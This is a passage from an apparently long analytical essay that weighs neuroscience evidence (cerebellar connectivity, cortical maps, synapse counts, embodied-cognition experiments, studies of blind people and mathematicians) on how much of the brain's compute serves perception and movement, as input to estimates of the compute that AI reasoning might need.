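An older approach uses body size to estimate how much of the brain serves the body. The encephalization quotient is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its size, and for humans it is about 7. Some researchers have supposed that the body needs the expected mass and that any excess is free for thinking. On that assumption, only a seventh of the human brain would serve the body, and the share premise would be badly wrong.

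But the result depends on which species are used to calculate the expected brain mass. Relative to other primates, the human quotient is about 3, which would assign a third of the brain to running the body. Herculano-Houzel used a different sample of primates and found that the human brain was within 10 per cent of its expected mass, which would leave almost nothing for thinking. The quotient also predicts intelligence poorly. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. An ordinary mammal's brain does more than run its body, so the expected mass is not a good measure of how much brain the body needs.

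### What the cerebellum does

Neuroscientists long regarded the cerebellum, which contains four-fifths of the brain's neurons, as an organ of movement. If they were right, the share premise is true by neuron count, almost regardless of what the cortex does.

*The organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity* (Buckner, Krienen and colleagues, 2011) reviews the reasons for the old view that the cerebellum mainly serves movement. Damage to the cerebellum severely disrupts movement but affects thinking more subtly. Anatomists who looked for links between the cerebellum and the prefrontal cortex found only a few.

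Those links were hard to find because no nerve fibre runs directly between the cortex and the cerebellum. Signals pass through relay cells in both directions, and conventional tracing methods stop at the first relay. In 2003, Kelly and Strick traced the connections in monkeys using viruses, including rabies, that spread from one neuron to the next. They found that the hand area of the motor cortex connects with two separate parts of the cerebellum, and that a prefrontal area connects with a region between them. That region receives signals from the prefrontal area and sends signals back, so it forms a loop with cortex that serves planning and not movement.

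Buckner and colleagues then mapped the whole human cerebellum using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They scanned 1,000 young adults resting with their eyes open. Activity rises and falls even at rest, and regions where it rises and falls together are often connected. The team first checked that this method could find the known maps of the foot, hand and tongue in the cerebellum, using 26 people who moved those body parts in the scanner. They then matched each point in the cerebellum to the cortical network whose activity it followed most closely. They made the map from 500 people and reproduced it in the other 500.

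Most of the cerebellum matched association cortex, the areas of the cortex not mainly tied to one sense or to movement. Each network's share of the cerebellum was roughly proportional to its share of the cortex, with a few exceptions. The main exception was the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, which had no counterpart in the cerebellum.

Later mapping studies support this. Habas (2021), in *Functional Connectivity of the Cognitive Cerebellum*, reports that the newer part of the cerebellum takes part in every major resting network, including those for language and attention. In 2018, Scott Marek and colleagues mapped ten people individually, because averaging many brains blurs the detail. They found that a network of frontal and parietal (upper rear) areas takes up more than twice as large a share of the cerebellum as of the cortex.

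These maps of the cerebellum have limits. Activity in two regions can rise and fall together because both receive signals from a third, or for reasons unrelated to wiring. Buckner and colleagues also assigned each point to the network that fitted best, even if another fitted almost as well. More importantly, a connection to a planning area doesn't show how much planning the cerebellum does. If more than half of the cerebellum serves thought, researchers need to explain why damage to it affects thinking only mildly, and why people born without one can still reason. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has suggested that the cerebellum mainly compensates for slow nerves, which might be unnecessary in fast electronics.

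The mapping studies are good evidence that most of the cerebellum does not mainly serve the motor cortex. That is enough to rule out counting all 69 billion of its neurons as serving movement when estimating movement's share of the brain. The studies provide only weak evidence about what the cerebellum contributes to the areas it works with.

### Synapses

The cerebellum also makes up a much smaller share of the brain by synapses than by neurons. Nearly all its neurons are tiny granule cells, which receive only about four or five inputs each. *Aging and the human neocortex* puts the number of synapses in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, at about 150 trillion. That is 6,000 to 9,000 per neuron, depending on the count of cortical neurons used.

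A rough estimate for the cerebellum needs only two kinds of cell. There are about 15 million Purkinje cells, and each may receive around 200,000 inputs:

69 billion granule cells × 5 inputs ≈ 0.3 trillion synapses

15 million Purkinje cells × 200,000 inputs = 3 trillion synapses

The total for the cerebellum is a little over 3 trillion synapses, about 2 per cent of the neocortex's total. The number of inputs to a human Purkinje cell is uncertain, and the estimate leaves out some less common cells. But even if the true total is ten times higher, the cerebellum would have less than a quarter as many synapses as the neocortex. Most of the cerebellum's synapses would be on Purkinje cells, which the NeuN stain misses.

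### Dividing the cortex

If the cerebellum has so few synapses, the share premise depends mostly on the cortex. David Van Essen, a neuroscientist at Washington University in St Louis, has mapped the human cortex by function. In his maps, vision takes up about 27 per cent of the surface, hearing 8 per cent, touch 7 per cent and movement 7 per cent, for a total of 49 per cent.

In macaque monkeys, perception and movement take up about three-quarters of the cortex. Vision accounts for more than half of the cortex, touch about 11 per cent, movement 8 per cent and hearing 3 per cent. The premise that these functions take up a large share of the brain therefore fits the macaque cortex better than the human one.

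The difference comes mainly from the growth of association cortex during human evolution. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the primary areas for movement, touch and vision are similar in size in humans and chimpanzees, although the human brain is about three times as large. According to *A Brain for Speech*, association areas at the front, side and top of the primate brain tend to grow together, while the sensory and motor areas change less.

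In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel reports that mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, whatever the size of the brain. In humans the ratio is slightly above four, even though sensory and motor areas make up a smaller share of the human cortex. One would expect a lower ratio if the cerebellum served only those areas. She concludes that the cortex and cerebellum evolved together and share cognitive as well as sensorimotor work.

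Elephants are a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum. They suggest that elephants may have so many cerebellar neurons because of sensorimotor specialisations.

The figure of 49 per cent for the human cortex is approximate, because which areas count as "visual" is partly a matter of choice. The areas nearest the start of the visual pathway respond to edges and movement. Areas further along recognise faces, objects and written words, and others direct attention to places. An engineer designing a machine to read scientific diagrams might want some of these functions, even if the machine never has to catch a ball. A margin of ten points either way seems reasonable, though this is a judgement. With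 that margin, the senses and movement take up roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the cortex.

### How much of the cortex is prefrontal?

Some people would count only the prefrontal cortex as the part that thinks. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* finds that this region holds about 1.2 billion neurons, which is 7.6 per cent of those in the cortex and less than 1.5 per cent of those in the whole brain. If abstract thought depended only on these neurons, it would need very little of the brain's hardware.

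The small figure comes partly from a narrow definition. The study counted as prefrontal only the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. This leaves out prefrontal tissue that lies further back, alongside the bundle. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives figures for a broader definition, under which the prefrontal cortex has 85 per cent of the neurons in the frontal lobe, and the frontal lobe has 34 per cent of those in the cortex:

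0.85 × 0.34 ≈ 0.29

The prefrontal share is then 29 per cent of cortical neurons, almost four times as large. *The prefrontal cortex* gives the same percentage for the region's share of the cortical surface, citing measurements by the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann. He put the chimpanzee's share at 17 per cent and the rhesus macaque's at 11.5 per cent.

Brodmann's figures suggest that the human prefrontal cortex grew out of proportion to the rest of the cortex. Mariana Gabi and colleagues compared neuron counts in humans and other primates, and found that the prefrontal region, narrowly defined, holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in all of them. *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News, 2016) reports their conclusion that people have more prefrontal neurons than other primates because they have more cortical neurons altogether.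 This doesn't rule out disproportionate growth, because a region can keep the same share of neurons while its share of the surface or its wiring grows.

The rest of the cortex also has functions beyond perception and movement. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, has studied what he calls the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become more active in many kinds of difficult task, such as those that involve memory, arithmetic or resisting a habitual response. In 2020 Moataz Assem, Duncan and colleagues located the network precisely in 449 people, using a map that divides each half of the cortex into 180 areas. Ten areas formed the core of the network, and 17 more took part less strongly. Outside the cortex, the activity was most prominent in the cerebellum and in the caudate, a part of the striatum.

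All 27 areas make up 15 per cent of the areas on the map, though the areas differ in size. This share does not measure how much cortex reasoning needs, because the experiments looked for areas that work harder on difficult versions of tasks than on easy ones. They would miss any area that both versions use equally. A scientist also relies on language and years of stored knowledge, which involve much of the remaining association cortex. Roughly a third of the cortex is neither sensorimotor nor part of Duncan's network, and an AI that did science would have to reproduce at least some of what that third does.

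### The share under each way of counting

An estimated 30 to 50 per cent of the cerebellum serves the senses and movement. The upper limit is half because most of the cerebellum corresponds to association cortex. The lower figure assumes that the cerebellum follows the proportions of Van Essen's map, but without vision. Hearing, touch and movement would then have 22 of the remaining 73 parts, or 30 per cent.

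The table combines these ranges with the 40 to 60 per cent for the cortex. Outside the cortex, it counts every part of the brain for which there is a figure as serving the senses, movement or regulation. This overstates their share, because the thalamus and striatum also work with association cortex.

| Way of counting | Cortex | Cerebellum | Rest of brain | Share for perception, movement and regulation |
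|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, if the whole cerebellum serves movement | 16 billion | 69 billion | under 1 billion | about 90% |
| Neurons, if 30–50% of the cerebellum is sensorimotor | 16 billion | 69 billion | under 1 billion | about 33–50% |
| Mass | 1,233 g | 154 g | about 120 g | about 45–65% |
| Cortical surface | 1,600–2,000 cm² | left out | left out | about 40–60% |
| Synapses | about 150 trillion | perhaps 3 trillion | no figure | about 40–60% |

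The surface area comes from *Length of the Neurogenic Period*. The row for mass allows for 30 to 100 per cent of the cerebellum being sensorimotor, a range that makes little difference because the cerebellum is a tenth of the brain's mass. The figure for the cortex includes the white matter beneath it, which is mostly long-distance wiring, and assumes that this wiring divides in the same proportions as the surface. The row for synapses assumes that they are spread evenly over the cortex.

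Synapses are the most suitable unit for the argument about AI, because Erdil's estimate of the brain's running compute and the estimate on which Carlsmith puts most weight both count signals arriving at synapses. The sensorimotor share should then be counted in synapses too. Counting it in neurons would subtract a great deal of compute for granule cells, which added very little to the total. Measured in synapses, the share is about 40 to 60 per cent. It may be more than half, as the share premise requires, but not by much, and leaving out all sensorimotor work would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2. A tenfold cut requires a share of 90 per cent, which these counts support only if one counts neurons and assigns the entire cerebellum to movement.

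### Why size is only a proxy

Even a perfect count of synapses would not show how much computation each region does, because this estimate counts computation only when a signal reaches a synapse, and firing rates vary. Carlsmith's range for the average rate spans a factor of ten. If the sensorimotor half of the cortex were at the top of that range and the rest at the bottom, it would do ten times as much computing per synapse. Its share of the cortex's computing would then be 10/11, or about 91 per cent, which would comfortably satisfy the share premise. If the rates were reversed, its share would be about 9 per cent. Tissue counts do not rule out a difference between regions, though one this large and consistent would be surprising.

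Neuron density also varies across the cortex. The prefrontal cortex, narrowly defined, has 10 per cent of the cortex's grey matter by mass but only 7.6 per cent of its neurons, so a gram of it holds about a quarter fewer neurons than average. Its neurons may be larger and have more connections, in which case each would do more work. People also differ, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites studies in which some had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others.

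The maps also assign each piece of cortex to one function, usually the one that makes it respond most strongly, but the same tissue can do more than one job. An area that responds mainly to sights may also help someone imagine rotating a molecule. Its synapses would then count toward both the sensorimotor share and the compute that reasoning needs, so a machine built to reason could not simply leave out their equivalent.

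## The case that abstract thought runs on sensory and motor systems

Many psychologists and philosophers think that the brain areas for seeing and moving also take part in abstract thought. Their position is part of embodied cognition, a family of views that thinking depends on the body and the brain systems that serve it. If they are right, the separability premise fails, and a machine built to reason would also have to do the work of those areas. Their best evidence comes from experiments on how people predict physical events. The evidence from language and mathematics is weaker, and almost none of the brain imaging shows that thought would suffer if the sensory and motor areas stopped contributing.

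### Thinking as partial re-enactment

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou set out the best-known theory of this kind in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999). He argued against the idea that the brain translates what it perceives into a separate code, much like a computer's, and thinks in that code. The symbol for a chair in such a code would have nothing in common with the look or feel of a chair. Barsalou objected that there was little direct evidence for such a code, and that nobody had satisfactorily explained how its symbols would get their meaning.

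In Barsalou's theory, the brain thinks by reusing perceptual activity, without translating it into a separate abstract code. Seeing a car produces a pattern of activity in the visual areas, and association areas record parts of that pattern. Later, with no car in sight, the association areas can partly re-create it in the visual areas. Records of many cars, including the sound of the engine and the feel of the seat, build up into a "simulator," which the brain runs to think about cars. The simulations are largely unconscious and always incomplete, so the theory is compatible with some people never noticing mental images.

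Abstract ideas are hard for this theory to explain, and Barsalou applied it to the idea of truth. Suppose someone says there is a balloon above a cloud outside. The listener simulates a balloon above a cloud, looks out of the window and compares the simulation with the scene. If they match, the claim is true. Barsalou proposed that people build the everyday idea of truth from many such comparisons, drawing partly on experience of their own mental acts. This account works well for claims that people can check by looking, but it is less clear what a mathematician would compare to grasp that there are infinitely many primes.

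### Mathematics as bodily metaphor

In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argued that people understand mathematics through metaphors that carry over patterns of inference from bodily experience. People do rely on space when they think about other things. Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Maps Out Ideas and Memories Like Spaces* (2019) gives the example of memory champions, who learn long lists of numbers by placing them around an imagined building.

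In one of Lakoff and Núñez's basic metaphors, arithmetic is collecting objects. Adding means pushing two piles together, and the result is the same whichever pile is moved, so a + b = b + a. A pile can't contain a negative number of objects, so people also treat arithmetic as motion along a path. Zero is the starting point, 3 is three steps to the right and −3 is three steps to the left. Multiplying by −1 moves a point from one side of zero to the other, which people can picture as a half turn about zero.

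The same picture helps with the square root of −1, which mathematicians write as i. No pile contains i objects. But if multiplying by i means a quarter turn, then doing it twice gives a half turn:

i × i = −1

Lakoff and Núñez explain infinity in a similar way. People are familiar with processes that go on and on and with processes that finish with a result, and they combine the two into the idea of an endless process with a final result.

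Albert Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and that the elements of his thinking were visual and in some cases muscular.

The theory is plausible as an account of how people come to understand i. It explains less about what an expert's brain does while she simplifies an equation containing i, because the rules of algebra give the right answer whether or not she pictures a rotation. A computer algebra program follows those rules without a body. Lakoff and Núñez could reply that the program manipulates i without understanding it, but the separability premise requires only that the reasoning be correct.

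### Old circuits with new jobs

In *Neural Reuse* (2010), the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson gave a broader reason to expect overlap. He argued that it is usually easier for evolution to put existing circuits to new uses than to build new ones, so most brain regions contribute to many kinds of task. If so, older regions should take part in more tasks, because they have had more time to gain new uses, and newer abilities should draw on more widely scattered regions, because the useful circuits could already be anywhere in the brain. Anderson compared large numbers of imaging experiments and found both patterns. Language, for example, used more scattered regions than vision.

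If Anderson is right, brain tissue usually does more than one job, and a region may be called "motor" only because movement was the first job researchers found it doing.

Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist at the Collège de France, developed a related theory about skills that people learn from their culture. Writing is only a few thousand years old, which is too recent for evolution to have built a circuit for it. Dehaene therefore proposed that learning to read takes over a patch of visual cortex that was already good at recognising shapes. He calls this neuronal recycling. In a lecture, Dehaene (2017) extended the idea to higher mathematics, which he thinks recycles areas for time, number and space. He also reported a suggestion by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke that language lets people combine these older systems and so get past their limits.

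In Anderson's theory, a circuit gains a new function over evolutionary time and generally keeps its old one. In Dehaene's, the change happens within one lifetime, and the new function competes with the old one for space. For example, when people learn to read, part of their visual cortex responds more to letters and less to faces. The difference matters for compute because a machine that reads would need to reproduce that area's processing of letters but not its processing of faces.

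### Four kinds of dependence

Thought could depend on sensory and motor systems in at least four ways, and they have different consequences for how much compute a finished machine needs.

Evolutionary dependence means that the circuits for reasoning descend from circuits for sensing and moving. Zador and colleagues stress that brains evolved together with bodies. A fly's visual system, for example, suits the patterns of motion that the fly's flight produces. This history may make a good design hard to find, but once engineers have one, the compute needed to run it doesn't depend on its evolutionary history.

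Dependence in development means that a person must see and handle things to acquire abstract ideas. Zador and colleagues describe infants as learning first by watching, then by discovering the effects of their own actions, and finally by experimenting. Dependence in development is one way to read Moravec's remark that sensorimotor knowledge supports reasoning. It could increase the compute needed to train a machine but not to run it, provided that the machine could reason afterwards without the sensory and motor parts it had used to learn.

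If abstract thought depends on sensory and motor circuits while it is happening, an adult uses those circuits each time she reasons, and reasons worse without them. A machine that reasoned this way would need more compute to run.

Reusing the same type of circuit means that reasoning has its own circuits, built to the same plan as those for vision or navigation. The argument that dangerous AI could need little compute already includes these circuits, because they are in the part of the brain that remains after subtracting perception and movement. The shared plan could still raise k, the relative amount of compute that chips need to do the same work, if natural selection made that plan very efficient.

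### Understanding sentences about action

Barsalou's theory implies that people use their motor systems to understand descriptions of actions. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak tested this in 2002. People read sentences that described movement towards them, such as "Art handed you the pen", or away from them, such as "You handed Art the pen". They judged whether each sentence made sense, and answered by moving a hand to a button nearer to the body or farther from it. If understanding the sentence involves simulating the movement, people should be quicker to start a real movement in the same direction.

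The effect appeared in a first experiment with 35 people, where it was 155 milliseconds against an average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. In a second experiment it was 170 milliseconds. Other researchers reported similar effects in the following years, and this action-sentence compatibility effect became part of the standard evidence for embodied cognition.

Doubts grew after 2015, when one researcher reported that eight of nine attempts to produce the effect had failed. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues then ran a much larger test, reported in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021). Eighteen laboratories recruited 1,492 people and analysed the results of 1,278. The team published its methods and predictions in advance. It decided that an effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to be of interest, and that one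 above 100 would agree with the earlier literature. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. Glenberg and Kaschak were both on the team, so hostility or incompetence is an unlikely explanation.

Morey and colleagues used a later version of the task, in which people listened to the sentences. Arguing that the original version remains untested on this scale seems a weak defence, because the team had to test one version first and had no strong reason to expect either to work better. The failure does not undermine other evidence, such as brain scans in which motor areas become active while people process language.

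Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza had already replied to evidence of that sort in 2008. They accepted that motor areas become active when people think about actions, but denied that this makes motor activity part of understanding. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but nobody concludes that they recognised it by salivating. Similarly, activity might spread to the motor system from a concept the person has already understood. Even very fast motor activity doesn't rule this out, because activity can spread through the brain in a fraction of a second. Mahon and Caramazza allowed that sensory and motor detail enriches a concept, but thought the concept could remain without it.

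Their reply applies to every imaging experiment in which a sensory or motor area becomes active during thought. To answer it, a defender of embodied cognition has to show that people think worse when the area is impaired. Cases of brain damage are the most direct test of this.

### Concepts as places

Grid cells help animals keep track of where they are. They lie in the entorhinal cortex, deep in the temporal lobe, and each one fires when the animal is at any of many spots in a room, arranged in a regular triangular pattern. A scanner cannot pick out single cells, so researchers rely on the pattern's symmetry. The pattern looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees, so they look for a brain signal that rises and falls six times as a person's direction of travel goes through a full circle.

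Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, looked for this signal in people who weren't travelling. They used drawings of a bird whose neck and legs could each vary in length. Each bird is a point on a map with neck length along one axis and leg length along the other, and a bird whose neck and legs change length at a constant ratio moves across the map in a straight line. People first learned which birds went with which Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second and imagined the change continuing for another four, as *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes. Then they chose the symbol the bird would have reached.

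The sixfold signal appeared in regions very similar to those active when people find their way through space. It was consistent both between scans taken within an hour of each other and between scans taken more than a week apart. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* (2023) reports that grid-like signals also seem to change as people approach a goal in a space of concepts, resembling the way the grid pattern in rodents changes around goals in physical space.

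The bird experiment suggests that the brain can arrange ideas in the way it arranges places. Ideas may borrow a navigation system, or ideas and places may both use something more general. In *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells*, Mok and Love (2019) argue for the more general system. They built a model that learns by sorting its inputs into clusters, with nothing in it designed for navigation. When the inputs were spread fairly evenly, as locations in a room are, the model developed grid-like patterns. Real concepts usually vary along many more dimensions and leave most combinations empty, and with inputs like these the same model produced patterns closer to human concepts. If Mok and Love are right, the brain reuses the same type of circuit for places and ideas, and "navigation" may be a misleading word for what it does, even in rats.

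The signal also doesn't always appear. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* looked for it using sounds that glided from one vowel to another, which also form a map with two axes, and did not find it. Even where the signal occurs, it may not guide behaviour. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had people learn the positions of several targets, then rotated all the targets by the same angle without warning. People quickly used the new positions of some targets to work out the others. The grid-like signal in parietal cortex also rotated, but it lagged behind their behaviour, so it can hardly have produced the quick adjustment.

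Even if people do think with their navigation circuits, this weakens the argument about AI only slightly. The share premise involves subtracting the cortex for vision, hearing, touch and movement, which does not include the entorhinal cortex.

### Predicting what will fall

Experiments on intuitive physics provide better evidence. A cook can see that a stack of plates is about to topple, and some researchers think the brain does this by running a rough simulation, like the physics engine in a video game. In *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016) looked for the brain regions that might run this simulation.

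In one experiment, 12 people watched videos of unstable towers of blocks. In some trials they judged on which side more blocks would land if the tower fell, and in others whether the tower had more blue or yellow blocks. Both tasks used the same videos and were equally hard. Eleven regions of cortex responded at least twice as strongly to the question about falling as to the one about color.

That question also required people to predict something and to attend to where each block was. So in a second experiment the same people watched two dots that either bounced around like billiard balls or moved as if one were chasing the other. One dot vanished for the last two seconds, and people had to work out where it went. Both kinds of video call for prediction and attention to position, but five of the eleven regions still responded more to the bouncing dots. Two were a matching pair, one on each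 side of the brain, in the premotor and supplementary motor areas, which prepare movements. The other three were in the parietal cortex, another matching pair and one more on the left.

The team then analysed scans of 65 people who had watched short clips without any task. Regions in much the same places responded most to clips that other people had rated as rich in physical events, such as objects rolling or colliding, and responded little to faces. So these regions respond to physical events even when people aren't asked to predict anything.

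The regions overlap considerably with those other researchers had linked to planning actions and using tools. Fischer and colleagues suggested that planning an action requires a model of the physical world, since someone who reaches for a glass has to allow for its weight and slipperiness. They noted, however, that the evidence for overlap came from separate experiments on different people. Fischer and Mahon (2022) later described a single network that supports handling objects, predicting physical events and planning actions. Mahon had earlier warned against reading too much into motor activity.

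One rival explanation is that these regions work on anything difficult. The team tested this by giving the original 12 people memory tasks of varying difficulty, and about 45 per cent of the physics regions responded to those too. But the overall pattern for physics differed reliably from the pattern for memory. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) also supports a specialised system. People who did well on one physical prediction task tended to do well on the others, and neither spatial ability nor working memory explained why.

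The other explanation is that people were imagining their own movements, but the dots and the passive clips gave them little reason to. *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain* (Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher, 2019) also found that the physics regions carry information about an object's mass in a form that stays the same across different materials, scenes and amounts of friction, which looks more like a variable in a physics equation than a memory of lifting something.

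Fischer and colleagues compare the premotor regions to graphics chips, which were designed to draw images but are now also used to train neural networks and simulate collisions, because all these jobs need similar calculations. On this analogy, the label "motor" describes only one use of the premotor regions. A machine that planned experiments might well need the calculations they perform, so an estimate of the compute needed for reasoning would be too low if it left them out as part of movement.

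How much science depends on them is unclear, because the team deliberately avoided textbook problems and used tasks that babies can partly manage. People are also surprisingly bad at putting this knowledge into words or diagrams. When asked to draw the path of an object dropped by someone who is moving, they often draw it falling straight down, although it keeps moving forward as it falls. They don't make this mistake when they have to catch the object. If explicit reasoning used the same simulation as catching, they should get the drawing right too.

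### What mathematicians use for mathematics

Mathematics is the most abstract reasoning that brain-imaging studies have examined in detail. *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) compared 15 professional mathematicians with 15 equally educated humanities specialists. Participants heard 72 mathematical statements, divided equally among analysis, algebra, topology and geometry, and 18 statements about history and nature. A third of each set were true, a third false and a third meaningless, and participants had four seconds to think before answering. The mathematicians judged 63 per cent of the mathematical statements and 65 per cent of the others correctly. The humanities specialists judged 37 per cent of the mathematical statements correctly, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

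Amalric and Dehaene (2018), in *Cortical circuits for mathematical knowledge*, drew on three imaging studies to reject the view that mathematics runs on language or on the system that stores general knowledge. When mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose in the parietal, lower temporal and prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. The four branches of mathematics tested used nearly the same areas, with only a little extra activity for geometry. These areas overlapped with those active when people did simple subtractions or just looked at numerals, even after the researchers had removed every statement that referred indirectly to numbers. There was essentially no overlap with the areas for language.

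These results fit recycling well. Some neurons in the parietal and prefrontal areas respond to particular quantities, even in monkeys, which have had no schooling. The mathematicians also responded less to faces in part of the right temporal lobe, as one would expect if some of that area had come to process formulas instead. Amalric and Dehaene urge caution about that finding, because nobody knows whether mathematical training caused the difference or whether the difference affects how mathematicians see faces.

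The results are harder to interpret for Lakoff and Núñez's theory. If thinking about sets meant imagining containers and thinking about functions meant imagining movement, different branches of mathematics might use rather different brain areas, but the areas hardly differed. Still, all the metaphors might rely on the same circuits for space. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (2023) offers another reading. When people memorised sequences of two sounds, more complex sequences produced more activity in the network for calculation, including premotor cortex. The sequences contained no shapes or positions, so perhaps the network handles structured patterns of any kind, and space and number are only familiar examples.

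The scans also don't show that mathematics grew out of the simpler skills. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari told Scientific American (*How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*) that arithmetic might lay the groundwork for advanced mathematics, or that advanced training might change how people do arithmetic. He suggested scanning people while they learn. If arithmetic does come first, then advanced mathematics depends on it to develop. Vision seems unnecessary even for that development. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) found a similar brain network in blind mathematicians.

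The network's location matters more for compute than its history. Most of it lies in association cortex and coincides with Duncan's multiple-demand network, which is active during difficult tasks. Amalric and Dehaene doubt that those areas are completely general, because easy mathematics activated them more than hard questions about history. Either way, the argument that dangerous AI needs little compute already includes most of this tissue.

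### Thought and bodily regulation

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has argued that good reasoning needs signals from the body. A person weighing a plan may get a sinking feeling and reject it before she has thought it through. Without such feelings, she would have too many options to consider. Damasio links these feelings to homeostasis, the process that keeps the body's temperature, energy and chemistry within safe limits.

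Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reply that staying alive is just one example of a hard, long-term goal. They accept that an agent needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad and that its symbols must refer to something outside themselves. But they think a program that acts online and sees the results can meet both requirements. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, and say that intelligence can do without it. That concession is a problem for the argument about dangerous AI if the science involves building and handling things.

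Damasio's theory would cost that argument little even if it were entirely correct, because so few of the brain's neurons regulate the body.

### How much dependence during thought would cost

The earlier formula for the machine's running compute, B × (1 − s) × k, assumes that reasoning uses none of the computing in the sensorimotor share s. Let r be the fraction of that computing that reasoning does use. The machine then needs about

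B × (1 − s + r × s) × k

The table uses k = 1 and gives the result as a share of the brain's compute. An s of 0.5 is close to the estimate from counting synapses, and 0.9 is the estimate from counting neurons with the whole cerebellum assigned to movement.

| Part of sensorimotor computing that reasoning uses (r) | If s is 0.5 | If s is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| One-fifth | 60% | 28% |
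| All | 100% | 100% |

The larger the saving people expect, the more their compute estimates would rise if the embodied-cognition critics were right. If the critics were entirely right, the estimate would only double with s at 0.5 but would grow tenfold with s at 0.9. With s at 0.9, it would nearly triple even if they were right about only one-fifth of the saving.

Nobody has measured r. Scans show where activity differs between two tasks, but that difference can't be converted into operations per second. Barsalou's theory suggests a value below 1, because his simulations leave out much of the original experience. Visual cortex matters most because it covers 27 per cent of the cortical surface, out of 49 per cent for all sensory and motor areas. *Inferring occluded projectile motion changes connectivity within a visuo-fronto-parietal network* (2024) reviews evidence that early visual areas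 represent physical events that people infer but can't see, much as they represent events people do see. If reasoning needed all of visual cortex working at its normal rate, r would be about 0.55. If the visual activity is a by-product, as Mahon and Caramazza would suspect, r could be close to zero.

A machine also doesn't have to reason as people do. Game consoles predict how a pile of blocks will fall by approximating the forces and collisions, without picturing the pile. They are given the position of every block, while a person has to work out the positions by looking. But an AI that plans from written measurements would often be given the positions too.

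## Reasoning in people who lack sight, movement or parts of the brain

Studying people who have never seen, cannot move or lack part of the brain is a more direct way than brain scanning to test whether thought needs the sensory and motor systems. Many of these people reason well, so reasoning evidently doesn't depend on sight or an able body. This is weaker evidence about compute than it seems, because someone who loses the use of an eye or a limb usually keeps the brain tissue that served it, which may take up other work. The most useful evidence on compute comes from adults with damage to limited parts of the cortex.

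### What blind people know about appearance

Aristotle thought that nobody could think without mental images, and *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that many sighted people share this intuition. Studying people blind from birth is an obvious way to test it. For *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth about animals, many of which they had probably never touched.

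Blind and sighted participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the team compared how often each group put them in the same pile. The correlation between the groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean their answers were unrelated.

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Their mistakes fit this explanation, since half of them thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. It would also explain the low figure for colour, which is hard to infer in this way because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. If blind people relied on remembering descriptions instead, colour should be the easiest of the three to learn. Sighted people described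 their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their descriptions of shapes were long and varied.

The blind group mainly lacked detailed knowledge. Both groups judged elephants to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently judged bears to be larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports a similar pattern in a later experiment, where the groups again differed most on animals.

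Growing up without vision therefore left these people without some facts about the world, but they could still reason about things they had never seen. Working out what a hippo's skin is like from the class of animal it belongs to requires abstract reasoning.

### Arithmetic in the "visual" cortex

A person born blind still has the cortex that would have served vision. *Absence of visual experience modifies the neural basis of numerical thinking* (Kanjlia, Lane and colleagues, 2016) investigated what this cortex does during arithmetic. The researchers scanned 17 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people as they listened to pairs of equations, such as 7 − 2 = x and 5 − 3 = x, and decided whether x was the same in both. In a control task, the participants decided whether two sentences had the same meaning.

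In both groups, the parietal area that usually handles numbers responded more to harder equations. In the blind group only, part of the visual cortex also responded more to harder equations. This part was more active for equations than for sentences, and more active for two-digit numbers than for single digits. Neighbouring parts of the visual cortex responded more to the sentences.

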